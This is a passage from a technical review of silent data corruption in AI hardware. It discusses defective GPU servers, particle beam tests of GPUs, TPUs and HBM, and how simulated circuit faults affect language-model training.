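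Server 6 would have looked fairly harmless in the earlier experiments, but on one of the two tasks, the model's loss jumped near the end of the run, too late for the model to recover. Models trained on servers 4 and 7 had similar jumps midway through the same task and recovered. Server 10 made errors constantly, yet the loss never spiked. A chip's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage it will do, and a simulation that varies only this rate could miss the most damaging runs.

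To judge whether the changed answers were unusual, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the healthy server with the data in a different order. On mathematics questions, this changed 57% of the answers, more than any defective server did. But on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, reshuffling changed 15% of the answers, and six defective servers changed more, up to 21%, according to the paper's appendix. Accuracy remained normal, however, and a single reshuffling is a rough standard of comparison.

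### Unstable training makes errors worse

The Amazon members of the group later trained language models from scratch on 12 defective servers, varying the settings that affect training stability. With a learning rate of 0.0005, the final loss on the worst server was only 0.17% higher than on a healthy one. At ten times that learning rate, five servers ended with a loss more than 0.5% higher, and one of them diverged, meaning its loss rose and didn't come back down. This higher rate was the riskiest for the defective servers, but it also gave the healthy server its lowest loss.

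Most of the damage at the high learning rate came from errors early in the run. When the researchers trained the first 2,000 steps on a healthy server and then moved to the defective ones, the worst final loss was 0.05% higher. But starting from a healthy checkpoint didn't always help. With another combination of settings, five defective servers again had clearly higher losses, although the healthy server trained smoothly over the same period.

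Model size also affected whether errors appeared. One server made no errors with a hidden size of 1,024 (the number of values that represent each piece of text inside the model) but made errors at 2,048. Another computed the researchers' standard model correctly but produced NaN values with a hidden size of 6,144. Larger models may use circuits that smaller ones leave idle, or keep the chip busier. Even when the researchers skipped the steps with NaN values, very large gradients continued to appear and training still diverged.

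The researchers then tried limiting the gradients. Their training program already scaled any gradient longer than 1 down to length 1, a common safeguard called norm clipping, but this does little against a single huge value. If one entry of a gradient of length 1 jumps to 1,000, clipping divides every entry by about 1,000, which leaves the wrong entry close to 1 and the correct ones close to 0.

A limit on each separate entry avoids this. With a fixed limit of 0.0002, no server diverged, but the loss on the healthy server rose from 2.61 to 2.67. Higher fixed limits left one server diverging. A more flexible method compares each entry g with V, the running average of its squared past values. If g² is greater than θV, the program replaces g with a value of the same sign and size

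√(θV)

With θ = 100, an entry can be at most ten times its usual size. This limit prevented divergence and reduced the worst increase in loss to 0.83%, but it made training on the healthy server slightly worse. None of the limits prevented the NaN values in the largest model. The researchers suspect that the faulty circuits cause these values and that how training proceeds has little to do with them.

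### Matrix units and ordinary arithmetic units

The studies disagree about which circuits fail more often. *SDCs in the Wild* concludes from the four GPUs in the format test that ordinary FP32 and FP64 units are more prone to errors than matrix units, possibly because high-precision circuits have more transistors that can fail. But six of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined failed in matrix multiplication or in attention, which also consists largely of matrix multiplications. They traced one of these faults to a matrix unit that failed in BF16.

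Ma and colleagues suspect the ordinary units more than the matrix units. They added checksums to the matrix multiplications in every linear layer, but these reported errors frequently on only one of the 15 servers. They suggest that manufacturers' tests may already remove most chips with faulty matrix multiplication, which would leave mainly other defects. But Lei and colleagues found their faulty matrix units in GPUs that had passed strict screening.

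The checksums could also have missed errors in matrix multiplication. For a sum of k products, they allowed a mismatch proportional to ku, where u is the relative rounding error of the number format. With k = 4,096, ku is about 0.0005 in FP32 but 32 in BF16, which is too large to be useful. The group therefore ran the test in FP32, although its other pre-training experiments used BF16. Defects can affect one format and not another, as they did on the ByteDance GPUs, so the test could have missed errors that occur only in BF16. Even in FP32, many of the errors may have been too small to exceed the limit. Lei and colleagues later caught faulty multiplications during BF16 training with a limit that adapts to the usual rounding error.

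The samples are too small to settle the question, and they may contain different types of chips. For now, a realistic set of simulated faults should include both kinds of unit.

### Defects that the samples leave out

These studies include only chips whose failures someone had noticed. More than half of the ByteDance GPUs had disrupted a training job, which favours defects with large or frequent effects. In the AEGIS deployment, by contrast, 15 of 18 incidents had caused no visible failure. The cloud provider's servers had failed stress tests, which favours defects that appear within the limited time of a test. Meta's Ripple tool covers its whole fleet within days using tests that last from milliseconds to seconds, so a collection of chips caught this way would probably contain few faults that appear only after hours of a particular workload.

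These samples therefore can't show how many chips in a fleet are defective or what error rate is typical. They may also exaggerate how much harm a typical defect does, although they do include mild cases, such as the very rare faults at ByteDance and the servers that completed all six fine-tuning tasks correctly.

The Harvard and Amazon experiments also differ from large training jobs because one defective server ran all the computation. In a job with 100 copies of the model, the program averages the gradients from all of them. If only one copy is faulty and the gradients are of similar size, a 5% error in its gradient shrinks to roughly 0.05% of the average. Averaging protects much less against extreme values. An entry that is 10¹² times too large still leaves the average about 10¹⁰ times too large, and a single NaN makes the average NaN.

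## Particle beam tests of GPUs, TPUs and memory

The chips in those experiments had lasting defects, so researchers could run them until they had enough errors to study. Each particle strike is a one-time event, and a single AI chip may go a thousand years between strikes that silently change a result. Researchers therefore place running chips in a beam of neutrons or protons to make strikes more frequent.

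The results suggest that at ground level, particle strikes cause only a minority of silent errors and about 1% or less of uncorrectable memory errors. The same chips would fail far more often in orbit, where companies have begun to test them.

### From hours of beam to failures in time

Flux is the number of particles that cross a square centimetre in a given time, and fluence is the total over the whole test. If N events occur at a fluence of Φ, the chip's cross-section is

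σ = N / Φ

The cross-section is an area. A chip with a cross-section of 10⁻⁸ cm² behaves as if it contained a target of that size and every particle that hit the target caused an event. Multiplying the cross-section by the natural flux at sea level, 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, gives the number of events per hour. Multiplying that by a billion gives the FIT rate:

FIT = σ × 13 × 10⁹

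*Trikarenos* (2024) reports a neutron test of a small processor chip. The beam delivered 4.9 million neutrons per square centimetre per second and a total of 688 billion per square centimetre, which takes about 39 hours at that rate. The same exposure would take six million years at sea level. The chip's 2.6 million bits of memory had 18,786 errors, all of them single-bit flips that the ECC repaired. The memory's cross-section is therefore about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ cm², which gives 355 FIT at sea level.

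This scaling only works if the beam causes the same events as natural radiation. The particles need a similar range of energies, so researchers use facilities such as ChipIr in Britain and LANSCE in the United States, whose neutrons resemble those from cosmic rays. Strikes also have to be rare enough that two almost never affect the same run of a program. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues kept the rate below one error per 1,000 runs. At that limit, about one run in two million would have two errors.

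The random uncertainty of a count N is about √N, which is less than 1% of the count for 18,786 errors but 50% for four. If no errors occur, the upper limit on the cross-section is about 3/Φ at 95% confidence.

### Neutrons on two generations of GPUs

In their 2022 study, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested two NVIDIA GPUs, the K40 and the newer V100. The K40 ran the object detectors YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN and the image classifier ResNet, while the V100 ran YOLOv3. The group aimed a narrow beam at the K40's processor to avoid its memory chips, and tested the K40 with ECC on and off. The V100's memory is too close to its processor for the beam to avoid, so they left its ECC on.

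The beam delivered 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, nearly a billion times the natural flux. The paper's introduction misprints this ratio as "8×", and its methods section gives it as eight orders of magnitude, although the paper's own figures work out to almost nine. Each network ran in the beam for at least 24 hours, equivalent to about 2.7 million years at sea level, so the paper's total of "more than 380,000 years" is much too low.

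Crashes and other detected errors outnumbered silent errors in every configuration. Turning ECC on made detected errors up to 30% more common, because double-bit errors then stop the program.

ECC removed many tolerable silent errors but few critical ones, which are those that change what the network recognises. Turning ECC on raised the critical share of silent errors from 8% to 61% for YOLOv1 and from 5% to 25% for Faster R-CNN. ECC corrects bit flips in stored values, which these networks often tolerate, but does not correct faults in the logic. For YOLOv3 on the V100, critical errors made up 21% of silent errors in FP16 and 27% in FP32.

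The paper states that ECC lowered the silent error rates by 21% for YOLOv1, 13.6% for Faster R-CNN and 22% for ResNet, but the figures fit better if the rates fell *to* these percentages of their previous level. Given the shares above, a reduction of only 21% would mean that ECC made critical errors in YOLOv1 six times as frequent, which is hard to believe. If the rates fell to the stated percentages, YOLOv1 would have had 13 critical errors with ECC for every 8 without it, and Faster R-CNN 3 for every 5. ECC would then have made little difference to critical errors, as the paper concludes.

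The group also tested matrix multiplication by itself, since it makes up 70% to 86% of the operations in these networks. One neutron usually corrupted more than one number in the result. The errors appeared as a single wrong number, a line along a row or column, a rectangular block, or a random scatter.

Lines of errors occur because every number in row 5 of a product AB, for example, depends on row 5 of A, so one wrong number in that row of A can corrupt the whole row of the result. ECC corrects many of these errors because they often start in registers and caches. Blocks occur because the GPU divides the result into tiles and assigns each tile to a group of threads. If a fault disrupts how the threads are scheduled or synchronised, a whole tile can be wrong. ECC doesn't prevent this, so blocks made up a larger share of the errors when ECC was on.

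In FP16, the V100's matrix units had fewer silent errors than its ordinary arithmetic units. In FP32, they had about 20% more, probably because they have to convert FP32 numbers to FP16 first. The matrix units caused more detected errors in both formats.

### Why one strike can corrupt 32 threads

An NVIDIA GPU fetches and decodes each instruction once for a group of 32 threads, called a warp. The threads then execute the instruction together, each on its own data. If a neutron flips a bit in an instruction waiting in a buffer, the instruction may turn into a different operation or write to the wrong register, and the same error occurs in all 32 threads. If several warps use the same copy of the instruction, the error can affect all of them.

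Hari, Rech and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*, measured how often this happens. They put K40s in neutron beams with ECC on and ran small programs that each repeated one type of instruction. The program for integer addition computed a Fibonacci series of about 45 numbers and kept each one in its own register. Each number is the sum of the two before it, so an error anywhere usually changes the last number, and the program checked only that one. If it was wrong, the program saved all the registers so the group could see where the error had started and which threads it had affected.

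Most of the wrong results affected only one or two threads. Whole-warp errors made up about a fifth of the wrong results across all seven instruction types, based on their summed relative rates. The share was about 28% for the fused multiply-add, which does most of the arithmetic in matrix multiplication on ordinary units. Every multiply-add error changed at least two bits or replaced the whole value. However, the sample is small and the K40 is an old design.

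### Comparing injected faults with the beam

Many simulations of particle strikes flip one bit in the result of one instruction. To test this fault model, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues corrupted instruction results in YOLOv3 on a V100 and compared the outcome with their beam tests. They injected four kinds of faults, 2,000 of each: a single bit flip, a random value in one thread, random values in all 32 threads of a warp, and zeros in all 32 threads.

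In FP32, random values across a warp caused critical errors in 50.1% of cases, and a random value in one thread did so in 39.0%. Single bit flips caused silent errors of any kind in only 2.9%. When the group combined the four kinds of fault, critical errors were 8.66 times as common as with single bit flips alone in FP32 and 3.53 times as common in FP16. The combined results closely matched the beam results, so single-bit injection had underestimated critical errors by roughly these factors.

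The agreement may be partly coincidence. The combined figures are close to a simple average of the four kinds, which means half the faults affected a whole warp, whereas Hari and colleagues had found a much lower share on the K40. The group also injected faults only while YOLOv3 was processing images that had produced critical errors during the beam tests, and these images may be unusually sensitive to faults.

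*Demystifying GPU Reliability* is more favourable to fault injection. It compared predictions from injected faults with neutron tests equivalent to more than 13 million years of natural exposure, and the predicted rates of silent errors were mostly within a factor of five of the measured rates. This doesn't contradict the factor of 8.66, which concerns only critical errors in one network, because a simulation can get the rate of silent errors roughly right and still underestimate their severity.

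Hari and colleagues combine the two methods. They use the beam to measure how often each instruction produces each error pattern, and injection to find how likely that pattern is to change the program's output. The rate of silent errors is the sum, over all instructions and patterns, of

beam rate of the pattern × probability that it changes the output

with each instruction weighted by how often the program uses it. The beam rates alone would overestimate silent errors, because many wrong intermediate results never affect the output.

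### Errors in HBM, and damage from the beam

Sullivan and colleagues put the V100's HBM2 memory in a neutron beam and unexpectedly found intermittent errors. The intense beam had damaged some memory cells, which natural radiation would rarely do, so counting these errors would have exaggerated the soft error rate. Repeated errors at the same address suggest such damage. ISIS Neutron and Muon Source's *NVIDIA uses ChipIr to reduce errors in GPU systems* (2022) confirms that the group was able to separate the errors caused by damage from soft errors.

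About three quarters of the remaining errors affected a single bit, and most of the others affected several bits of the same byte. SECDED can correct only the single-bit errors.

A code that treats each byte as one symbol suits the multi-bit errors better. Kim and colleagues explain that a Reed–Solomon code, a common code of this type, needs two check symbols for each symbol it can correct, no matter how many bits in that symbol are wrong. Sullivan and colleagues compared single-bit and symbol codes suited to the error patterns they had found. Their codes lowered the risk of silent corruption and reduced uncorrectable errors by a factor of up to 7.87.

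According to Kim and colleagues, newer HBM4 memory chips store 32 check bits with every 32 bytes of data and can correct any errors within one aligned 16-bit block. But they also cite a report that HBM3 devices signalled many errors despite having their own ECC. These errors probably arose in the wiring between the memory cells and the processor, which the chip's internal ECC doesn't cover.

### Google's TPU in a proton beam

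The NVIDIA studies published only relative error rates. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues say this was to protect business-sensitive information. Google has published absolute rates for its own AI chip, the TPU, because it wants to run data centres on satellites. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues tested a Trillium TPU (v6e) and its host server with 67 MeV protons at the University of California, Davis (*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, 2025).

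A beam eight centimetres wide covered the whole TPU package, including the HBM. The chip ran at full power with its heatsinks on, so the beam had to come from below, through the chassis, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board. The protons lost some energy on the way. The group ran memory stress tests, computing tests that used little HBM, and a complete transformer model.

The results are in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. In this beam, one rad corresponded to about 7.9 million protons per square centimetre. The planned orbit would expose a chip to about 150 rad per year behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, so dividing 150 by the dose per event gives the expected number of events per year:

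| Event | Average dose per event | Cross-section per chip | Events per year in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 14.4 to 20 rad | 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² | 7.5 to 10 |
| Uncorrectable HBM error | 44 rad | 3 × 10⁻⁹ cm² | 3.4 |
| TPU system crash | 5,000 rad | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ cm² | 0.03 |
| Host crash from its processor | 450 rad | – | 0.33 |
| Host crash from its memory | 400 rad | – | 0.38 |

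The HBM figure is an average over 203 events. The group couldn't count corrected HBM errors because the memory's firmware reports them only above a threshold. Some results were wrong without any ECC warning, and the group attributes most of these silent errors to the TPU's logic and on-chip memory.

A single TPU in orbit would therefore have a silent error every five to seven weeks. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that, at one inference per second, this would affect about one in three million inferences, a rate they consider probably acceptable. They leave open how the errors would affect training. A training job on 10,000 TPUs in orbit would have a silent error every five to seven minutes and an uncorrectable HBM error about every 15 minutes. Based on the published training runs, a job of that size on the ground would have a silent error every six to 15 days. Restarting from a checkpoint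 after every error would be impractical in orbit, so the system would have to correct most errors while training continued.

Radiation also causes lasting damage, because charge gradually builds up in the chip's insulating layers. The planned satellites would receive about 750 rad over their five years in orbit. The HBM began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad, while the other tests still ran correctly on a chip that had received 15,000 rad. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that earlier NASA tests of commercial GPUs found no permanent failures up to 6,000 rad, although the GPUs sometimes needed a reset.

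These forecasts assume that all radiation in orbit acts like the test beam. Space also contains heavy ions, which leave a much denser trail of charge than protons do. According to the National Academies' *Testing at the Speed of Light* (2018), heavy-ion tests are usually the most reliable way to bound the risk from single strikes. A NASA review finds that proton tests of whole circuit boards reduce the worst-case estimate only tenfold compared with no test data. Tests in orbit can now check the forecasts directly. An NVIDIA H100 was operating on a satellite by December 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2025). Google launched its first AI chips into space in 2026, according to Barrett's *Could AI data centers run in space?* (2026).

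### An accelerator that kept answering "bird"

A single particle strike can corrupt many answers in a row. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) exposed a small computer board to protons of 20 to 58 MeV. The board ran Linux and Tensil, an open-source AI accelerator, on a configurable chip. The accelerator classified ten test images repeatedly in blocks of 100 inferences, and the program reloaded the model and the chip's configuration after each block.

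In one block, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the images showed a bird. The program kept running at its normal pace, power readings were normal, and the system log had no relevant message. A memory test had passed just before the block. The scheduled reload ended the observation, and the next block failed to run, so it is unclear whether the reload would have fixed the problem.

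Another block had three wrong answers. Seven other faults stopped the program. Two required restarting the program, four required a reboot or reset, and the last ended only after the group turned off the beam and cut the board's power.

The 39 wrong answers probably came from one fault whose effects persisted. For example, a strike could have changed a constant in the model, since the board's main memory has no ECC, or left part of the calculation circuit stuck. A simulation that corrupts one operation during one inference would miss such a fault, and one that treated the 39 answers as independent errors would overestimate the number of faults by a factor of 39.

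Only a check of the answers caught the error, and that check recorded only the predicted class. Memon and colleagues cite a neutron test of a similar system in which numerical errors changed the class in 46 runs and left it unchanged in 2,886. A class check would have missed 98% of those silent errors.

All nine faults occurred under a wide beam that also covered the board's memory and other components, and none occurred under a narrower beam aimed at the processor. The difference could be due to the surrounding components or to accumulated radiation, since all the narrow-beam runs came first. The group had records of the answers for only 62 of 92 blocks, so it may have missed other silent errors.

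### A rough estimate for data centres

Google's figures allow a rough estimate of how often strikes cause silent errors on the ground. If neutrons at sea level are as likely to cause an error as the protons in the test, a cross-section of 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² gives

(6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹) × 13 × 10⁹ ≈ 80 to 120 FIT

At about 100 FIT, one chip would have a silent error every 10 million hours, or about 1,100 years. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have one about every six weeks, and a training run the size of Llama 3's would have about two.

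One would expect three or four such errors in 35 million device-hours. All 18 incidents that AEGIS caught in that time came from lasting faults, which puts the rate of detectable one-off faults below about 86 FIT. The estimate may therefore be somewhat too high for ByteDance's GPUs, or AEGIS may have missed some particle strikes.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. High-energy protons and neutrons cause errors in a similar way, by hitting atomic nuclei in the chip, but the test protons had lost energy on the way and natural neutrons have a wide range of energies. An H100 would have fewer silent errors than the TPU if many of the TPU's errors came from on-chip memory without the ECC that the H100 has. Google's test also counted errors in a particular set of programs, and other programs might mask more or fewer of them. The error rate also depends on location, since a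 data centre at high altitude receives several times as many neutrons as one at sea level.

The same calculation for HBM gives about 40 FIT for uncorrectable errors, compared with about 3,500 FIT for the A100s on the Delta supercomputer and about 11,300 for its H100s. By this estimate, particle strikes would explain about 1% of the A100s' uncorrectable memory errors and even less of the H100s'. The chips' different amounts of memory are unlikely to account for a hundredfold gap. A small contribution from strikes also fits the clustering of errors on a few GPUs that Oles and colleagues found on Summit.

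*DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (2024) reports a similar mismatch in the ordinary memory of two computer systems in Barcelona, monitored over overlapping periods. One logged 4.5 million corrected errors in 2,000 billion megabyte-hours, and the other logged 25 million errors in 135 million megabyte-hours. Per megabyte-hour, the second system had about 80,000 times as many errors. The systems used different types of memory but were exposed to nearly the same cosmic radiation, so most of the second system's errors must have had another cause.

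## Simulating faults in the chip's circuits

Beam tests show how often a chip fails, but rarely which circuit failed. In a simulation, researchers can choose the faulty wire, follow the error to the program's output, and repeat the test for thousands of other wires. Circuit simulations are far too slow to train a network, so researchers simulate short calculations, record the errors, and copy them into normal training runs.

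A group from NVIDIA and two universities used this approach in 7,664 training runs with simulated defects. Most runs produced a model about as good as one trained on healthy hardware. This is encouraging, but the simulated defects may have been milder than real ones.

### Levels of simulation

Researchers can insert a fault at four main levels:

| Level | What the researcher corrupts | What this captures | What it misses |
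|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | A wire or storage element in the chip's design | How a fault spreads through the logic, or disappears on the way | Long programs, because it is so slow |
| Microarchitecture | A buffer or cache in a simplified model of the chip | Storage faults and the movement of data | Many control signals and the small registers inside arithmetic units |
| Instruction | The result of an instruction on a real GPU | Crashes, wrong addresses and errors shared by many threads | How a physical fault would have changed the instruction |
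| Tensor | A weight, activation or gradient | The network's response to wrong numbers | Which numbers a physical fault would change |

Circuit-level studies use either a gate-level model, which lists every logic gate, or a more compact register-transfer level (RTL) model, which describes the registers and the logic between them.

*ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) measured how long RTL simulation takes on Gemmini, an AI accelerator with an open design. Simulating the complete chip as it ran the first layer of the image classifier ResNet50 took between 29 minutes and more than six hours, depending on the size of the accelerator. That layer requires about 118 million multiplications. Training GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights, requires about three times as many multiplications for each word fragment. Even at the fastest measured speed, each fragment would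 take about an hour and a half to simulate, and a modest training text of 100 million fragments would take about 17,000 years.

Tonetto and colleagues avoided most of this time by running the network in ordinary software and simulating only the small block of multiplications that contained the fault at the circuit level. On average, this took 6% longer than flipping bits in software. They injected nearly 42 million transient faults into ten image classifiers that use eight-bit integers. Flips in software variables changed the predicted class in 2.98% of cases on average, compared with 0.55% for flips in the circuit's registers. The ratio between the two rates was smallest for GoogLeNet, at 1.6, and largest for the two vision transformers, at about 11.

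Software injection overestimated the danger because many flipped registers never affect a result. For example, a wrong weight has no effect if the circuit multiplies it by zero. But a single flip can also corrupt many results. Gemmini's multipliers form a grid, and each one passes data to its neighbours. If a certain control bit flips, a multiplier replaces its running total with the one from the multiplier above, and the error travels down the rest of the column.

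Flipping one number in software therefore exaggerates how often a fault matters but can understate the damage when it does. This helps explain why single flips instead underestimated critical errors in the neutron tests on the V100.

### Permanent faults at the instruction level

NVIDIA's NVBitFI tool works at the instruction level, modifying a program so that chosen instructions return wrong results on a healthy GPU. *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues, 2022) extended the tool to permanent faults. Each register fault held one bit at 0 or 1 for the whole program, always in the same register and thread on the same multiprocessor (one of the blocks of processing units that make up a GPU).

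More than 60% of the register faults crashed or hung the image classifiers LeNet and AlexNet, while at most 2.73% changed the predicted class. Faults in LeNet's floating-point calculations caused a crash in 4% of cases and had no effect in 92%. Register faults probably cause more crashes because registers also hold memory addresses, and a wrong address often stops the program. An experiment that corrupts only tensors can't reproduce these crashes. The group considers its arithmetic results optimistic because it flipped only one bit at a time.

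Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues later simulated faults in the circuits that fetch, decode and schedule instructions, using an open model of an old NVIDIA GPU (*Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management*, 2023). They sorted the resulting errors into 13 types and injected them into 15 programs on a modern GPU. The whole study took 503 hours. Simulating a complete GPU at gate level would have taken 14.5 hours for each fault in each program, or about 1,242 years in total.

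Errors that selected the wrong operation or register stopped the program in about nine out of ten cases. Errors that switched the wrong threads or groups of threads on or off caused silent corruption in 54% to 61% of cases. For most error types, almost every error affected LeNet and the object detector YOLOv3.

### Stuck-at faults and late signals

Most of these studies of lasting defects use stuck-at faults (a wire fixed at 0 or 1), but many real defects make a signal arrive late. Tung and colleagues chose stuck-at faults because commercial simulation tools generally don't support more accurate models. They argue that this choice barely affects the pattern of errors, because an error spreads through the same logic whether the wire is stuck or slow.

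This is plausible for a single slow wire, but less so when low voltage, heat or ageing slows a whole circuit. A circuit that adds two numbers carries digits from the lowest bit towards the highest, so the highest bits are usually ready last and are the most likely to be wrong if the clock ticks too early. *READ* (2023), a paper on accelerator reliability, reports that timing errors usually occur in the most significant bit. By contrast, Tung and colleagues found that stuck-at faults flipped high bits less often than low ones and affected exponent bits least. A simulation based on stuck-at faults could therefore underestimate the size of timing errors.

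Timing errors also accumulate, because each output is the sum of many products. If each multiplication and addition fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N fails is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With a failure rate of one in a million and 4,096 products per output, about 0.4% of outputs would be wrong.

The rate of timing errors also depends on the data. *FATE* (2018) simulated these errors in a grid of 65,000 multipliers similar to Google's TPU. Errors became more frequent as the voltage fell, and their rate also varied significantly from one layer of the network to the next.

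### What a simulated GPU gets wrong

Tung and colleagues spent over three million simulator hours on a gate-level model of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, cut down to two multiprocessors. They ran 63 short programs and found about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, which contained 600 million wrong values. Half of these values were zeros, 48% were other ordinary numbers, and 1% were NaN or infinite.

The output memory initially contained zeros, so a thread that never wrote its result left a zero behind. Training programs often reuse memory without clearing it, so a missing result could leave an old number there instead.

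The 1% figure is a share of wrong values, not of faults. One fault can corrupt millions of values, and a single NaN among them is enough to trigger a check for NaN and infinity, so the check may catch more than 1% of faults.

Faults in control circuits often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a multiprocessor's output. Each fault in an arithmetic unit corrupted fewer values, but these units take up most of the chip's area, so they would contain most of the defects if defects were spread evenly.

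### From the H100's circuits to a training run

Tyagi and colleagues developed a method called LLM-PRISM to test how such errors affect training. They started with the RTL of the H100, the GPU on which they later trained their models. They extracted calculations from real training, replayed them in the simulator, and placed stuck-at faults in the arithmetic units, registers and caches. The number of faults in each unit was proportional to its area on the chip.

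For each fault, the group recorded an error signature, which describes the bits that changed and the size and pattern of the error. It collected more than 6,000 signatures. In the training runs, it used only signatures from faults that had escaped the chip's error detection and changed a result.

The paper illustrates three faults. A fault in a tensor core corrupted three-by-three patches of numbers, always in the same bit. A fault in an ordinary arithmetic unit left most results correct but produced a few scattered outliers, some of them very large. A fault in a line of the L1 cache corrupted an entire row of a matrix, mostly in the high-order bits.

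A small example shows how the tensor-core signature differs from a random flip. Suppose the affected bit is the lowest exponent bit of a BF16 number, so that flipping it either doubles or halves the value. The table shows one patch of a larger matrix:

| Version | First row | Second row | Third row | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Tensor-core signature | 1, 1, 0.125 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 1, 0.125, 1 | 6.75 |
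| Same bit stuck at 1 | 1, 1, 0.25 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.25, 1 | 7.5 |
| One random flip | 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 | 4.75 |

The random flip, here in the highest mantissa bit, changes one number, while the signature changes nine numbers in three rows, and none of the nine looks suspicious. A random flip has a one in 16 chance of hitting the highest exponent bit, where the error would be much easier to notice.

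The third version shows what would happen if a wire stuck at 1 carried this bit directly to the output. Only the six values with a 0 in that position change. The signature method flips the bit in all nine values, so it doesn't capture how the fault's effect depends on the data.

The group modified Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training language models, to apply the signatures. Three of the fault model's seven parameters stay fixed during a run: the faulty GPU, the step at which the fault begins, and the error rate r. At each later step, the fault occurs with probability r. When it does, the software randomly chooses the layer, the kind of tensor, the affected block and the bit pattern.

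The software's choice of bit pattern is weighted towards single-bit flips. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Tung and colleagues, whose team shares members with this one. Most of the bit-flip events in their results changed several bits.

### Results of the training runs

Tyagi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small 4,681 times and GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million weights, 2,983 times, using 16 H100s for each run. They measured each final model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. Healthy training of the small model gave a perplexity of 28.54, and repeated healthy runs differed by up to 1%, so the group counted a model as unchanged if its perplexity was within 1% of the healthy value.

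The results for GPT-2 Small depended strongly on the number format:

| Format | Unchanged | Changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (eight-bit floating point) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The paper ranks FP8 as the most resilient format, followed by BF16 and FP16. It bases this ranking on how widely perplexity varied, which favours FP8 because most of its failed runs crashed. Ranking the formats by the share of models left unchanged reverses the order. An operator might still prefer FP8's failures, since a crash is easier to notice than a slightly worse model.

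Tyagi and colleagues attribute the higher crash rates of BF16 and FP8 to their narrower range of values. This may be true of FP8, but BF16 has a much wider range than FP16. BF16's crashes are more likely due to its longer exponent, which makes the worst errors from a bit flip much larger.

At error rates from 0.001 to 0.01, perplexity was indistinguishable from normal in all three formats. Damage appeared at 0.05, or one step in 20. Even at a rate of 1, the median FP16 model had a perplexity of 28.58, but the worst 5% of models were at about 192 or higher. Faults did more harm when they began earlier in training.

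The effect of a fault also depended on which tensor it hit. At the same error rates, faults in the outputs of the forward pass, or in the gradients passed back between layers, crashed up to about 60% of runs, while faults in the gradients of the weights did little harm. Tyagi and colleagues point out that the optimiser smooths weight gradients over several steps and that training averages them across GPUs. Averaging is probably not the whole explanation, because an error in the forward pass also reaches the weights through averaged gradients. Unlike an error in a weight gradient, though, a forward error can spread through all later layers and affect many gradients at once.

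### What checks for NaN and infinity missed

When the loss becomes NaN or infinite, training software commonly skips the update and halves the loss scale, a factor that keeps small gradients from being rounded to zero. The group ran training with and without this check. Without the check, crashes were the most common bad outcome in FP16 at rates of 0.05 and above. With it, many of these runs recovered after a spike in the loss.

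The check can't catch errors that remain finite. In some runs the loss settled above its normal level without becoming NaN. Among models that finished training, perplexity rose by up to about 600% in FP16 and 400% in BF16, but by less than 1% in FP8. The check made large increases rarer but didn't eliminate them.

The FP16 results for GPT-2 Small give a rough idea of how much the check misses. The loss became NaN or infinite at least once in 14.6% of runs, and about 60% of those, or roughly 9% of all runs, finished with a worse model. Perplexity changed in 11% of all runs, so in roughly 2% of runs, about a fifth of those with changed models, the loss never became NaN or infinite.

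In other runs, the loss looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the healthy model. Such drift alone is weak evidence of damage, because the experiments on defective servers showed that almost any small difference causes it. Tyagi and colleagues therefore tested BF16 versions of GPT-2 Medium on two sets of language questions. Even models with nearly normal perplexity scored lower than healthy ones. Healthy models' scores can also differ, so small drops are hard to interpret.

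### Is a coin toss realistic?

On the defective GPUs studied in *SDCs in the Wild*, errors depended strongly on the input data, but identical work often failed on only some attempts. A realistic model would therefore inject errors at random, with a probability that depends on the program and the data instead of being the same at every step.

The timing of errors could change the outcome of training even if the average rate stayed the same. Suppose a defect causes 100 errors in 10,000 steps. If the errors occur at random, they are about 100 steps apart on average, and training has time to recover. If they instead depend on the size of the gradients, training might enter the triggering range just once and produce 100 errors in a row. If each error produced a NaN, ten would be enough to reduce the loss scale to about a thousandth of its earlier value, and the model would learn nothing during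 the skipped steps. The defective servers in the Harvard and Amazon experiments often failed in bursts.

The method may also understate permanent faults. As Tyagi and colleagues describe it, an error rate of 1 corrupts one randomly chosen block in one layer at each step. A tensor core that always failed would corrupt its share of the work in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. This difference could be one reason the median model was almost unaffected by an error rate of 1.

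*Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023) models more of how a fault's effect depends on the data. It uses the design of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, to work out which numbers pass through a given wire. A fault can affect, for example, one of every 16 outputs that the accelerator computes together. The software then forces one bit of those numbers to 0 or 1 for the rest of training, so a number whose bit already has that value doesn't change. The paper checks this method against 25,000 RTL simulations, then reports 102,800 experiments that trained an image classifier, an object detector and a translation model on Google's TPUs.

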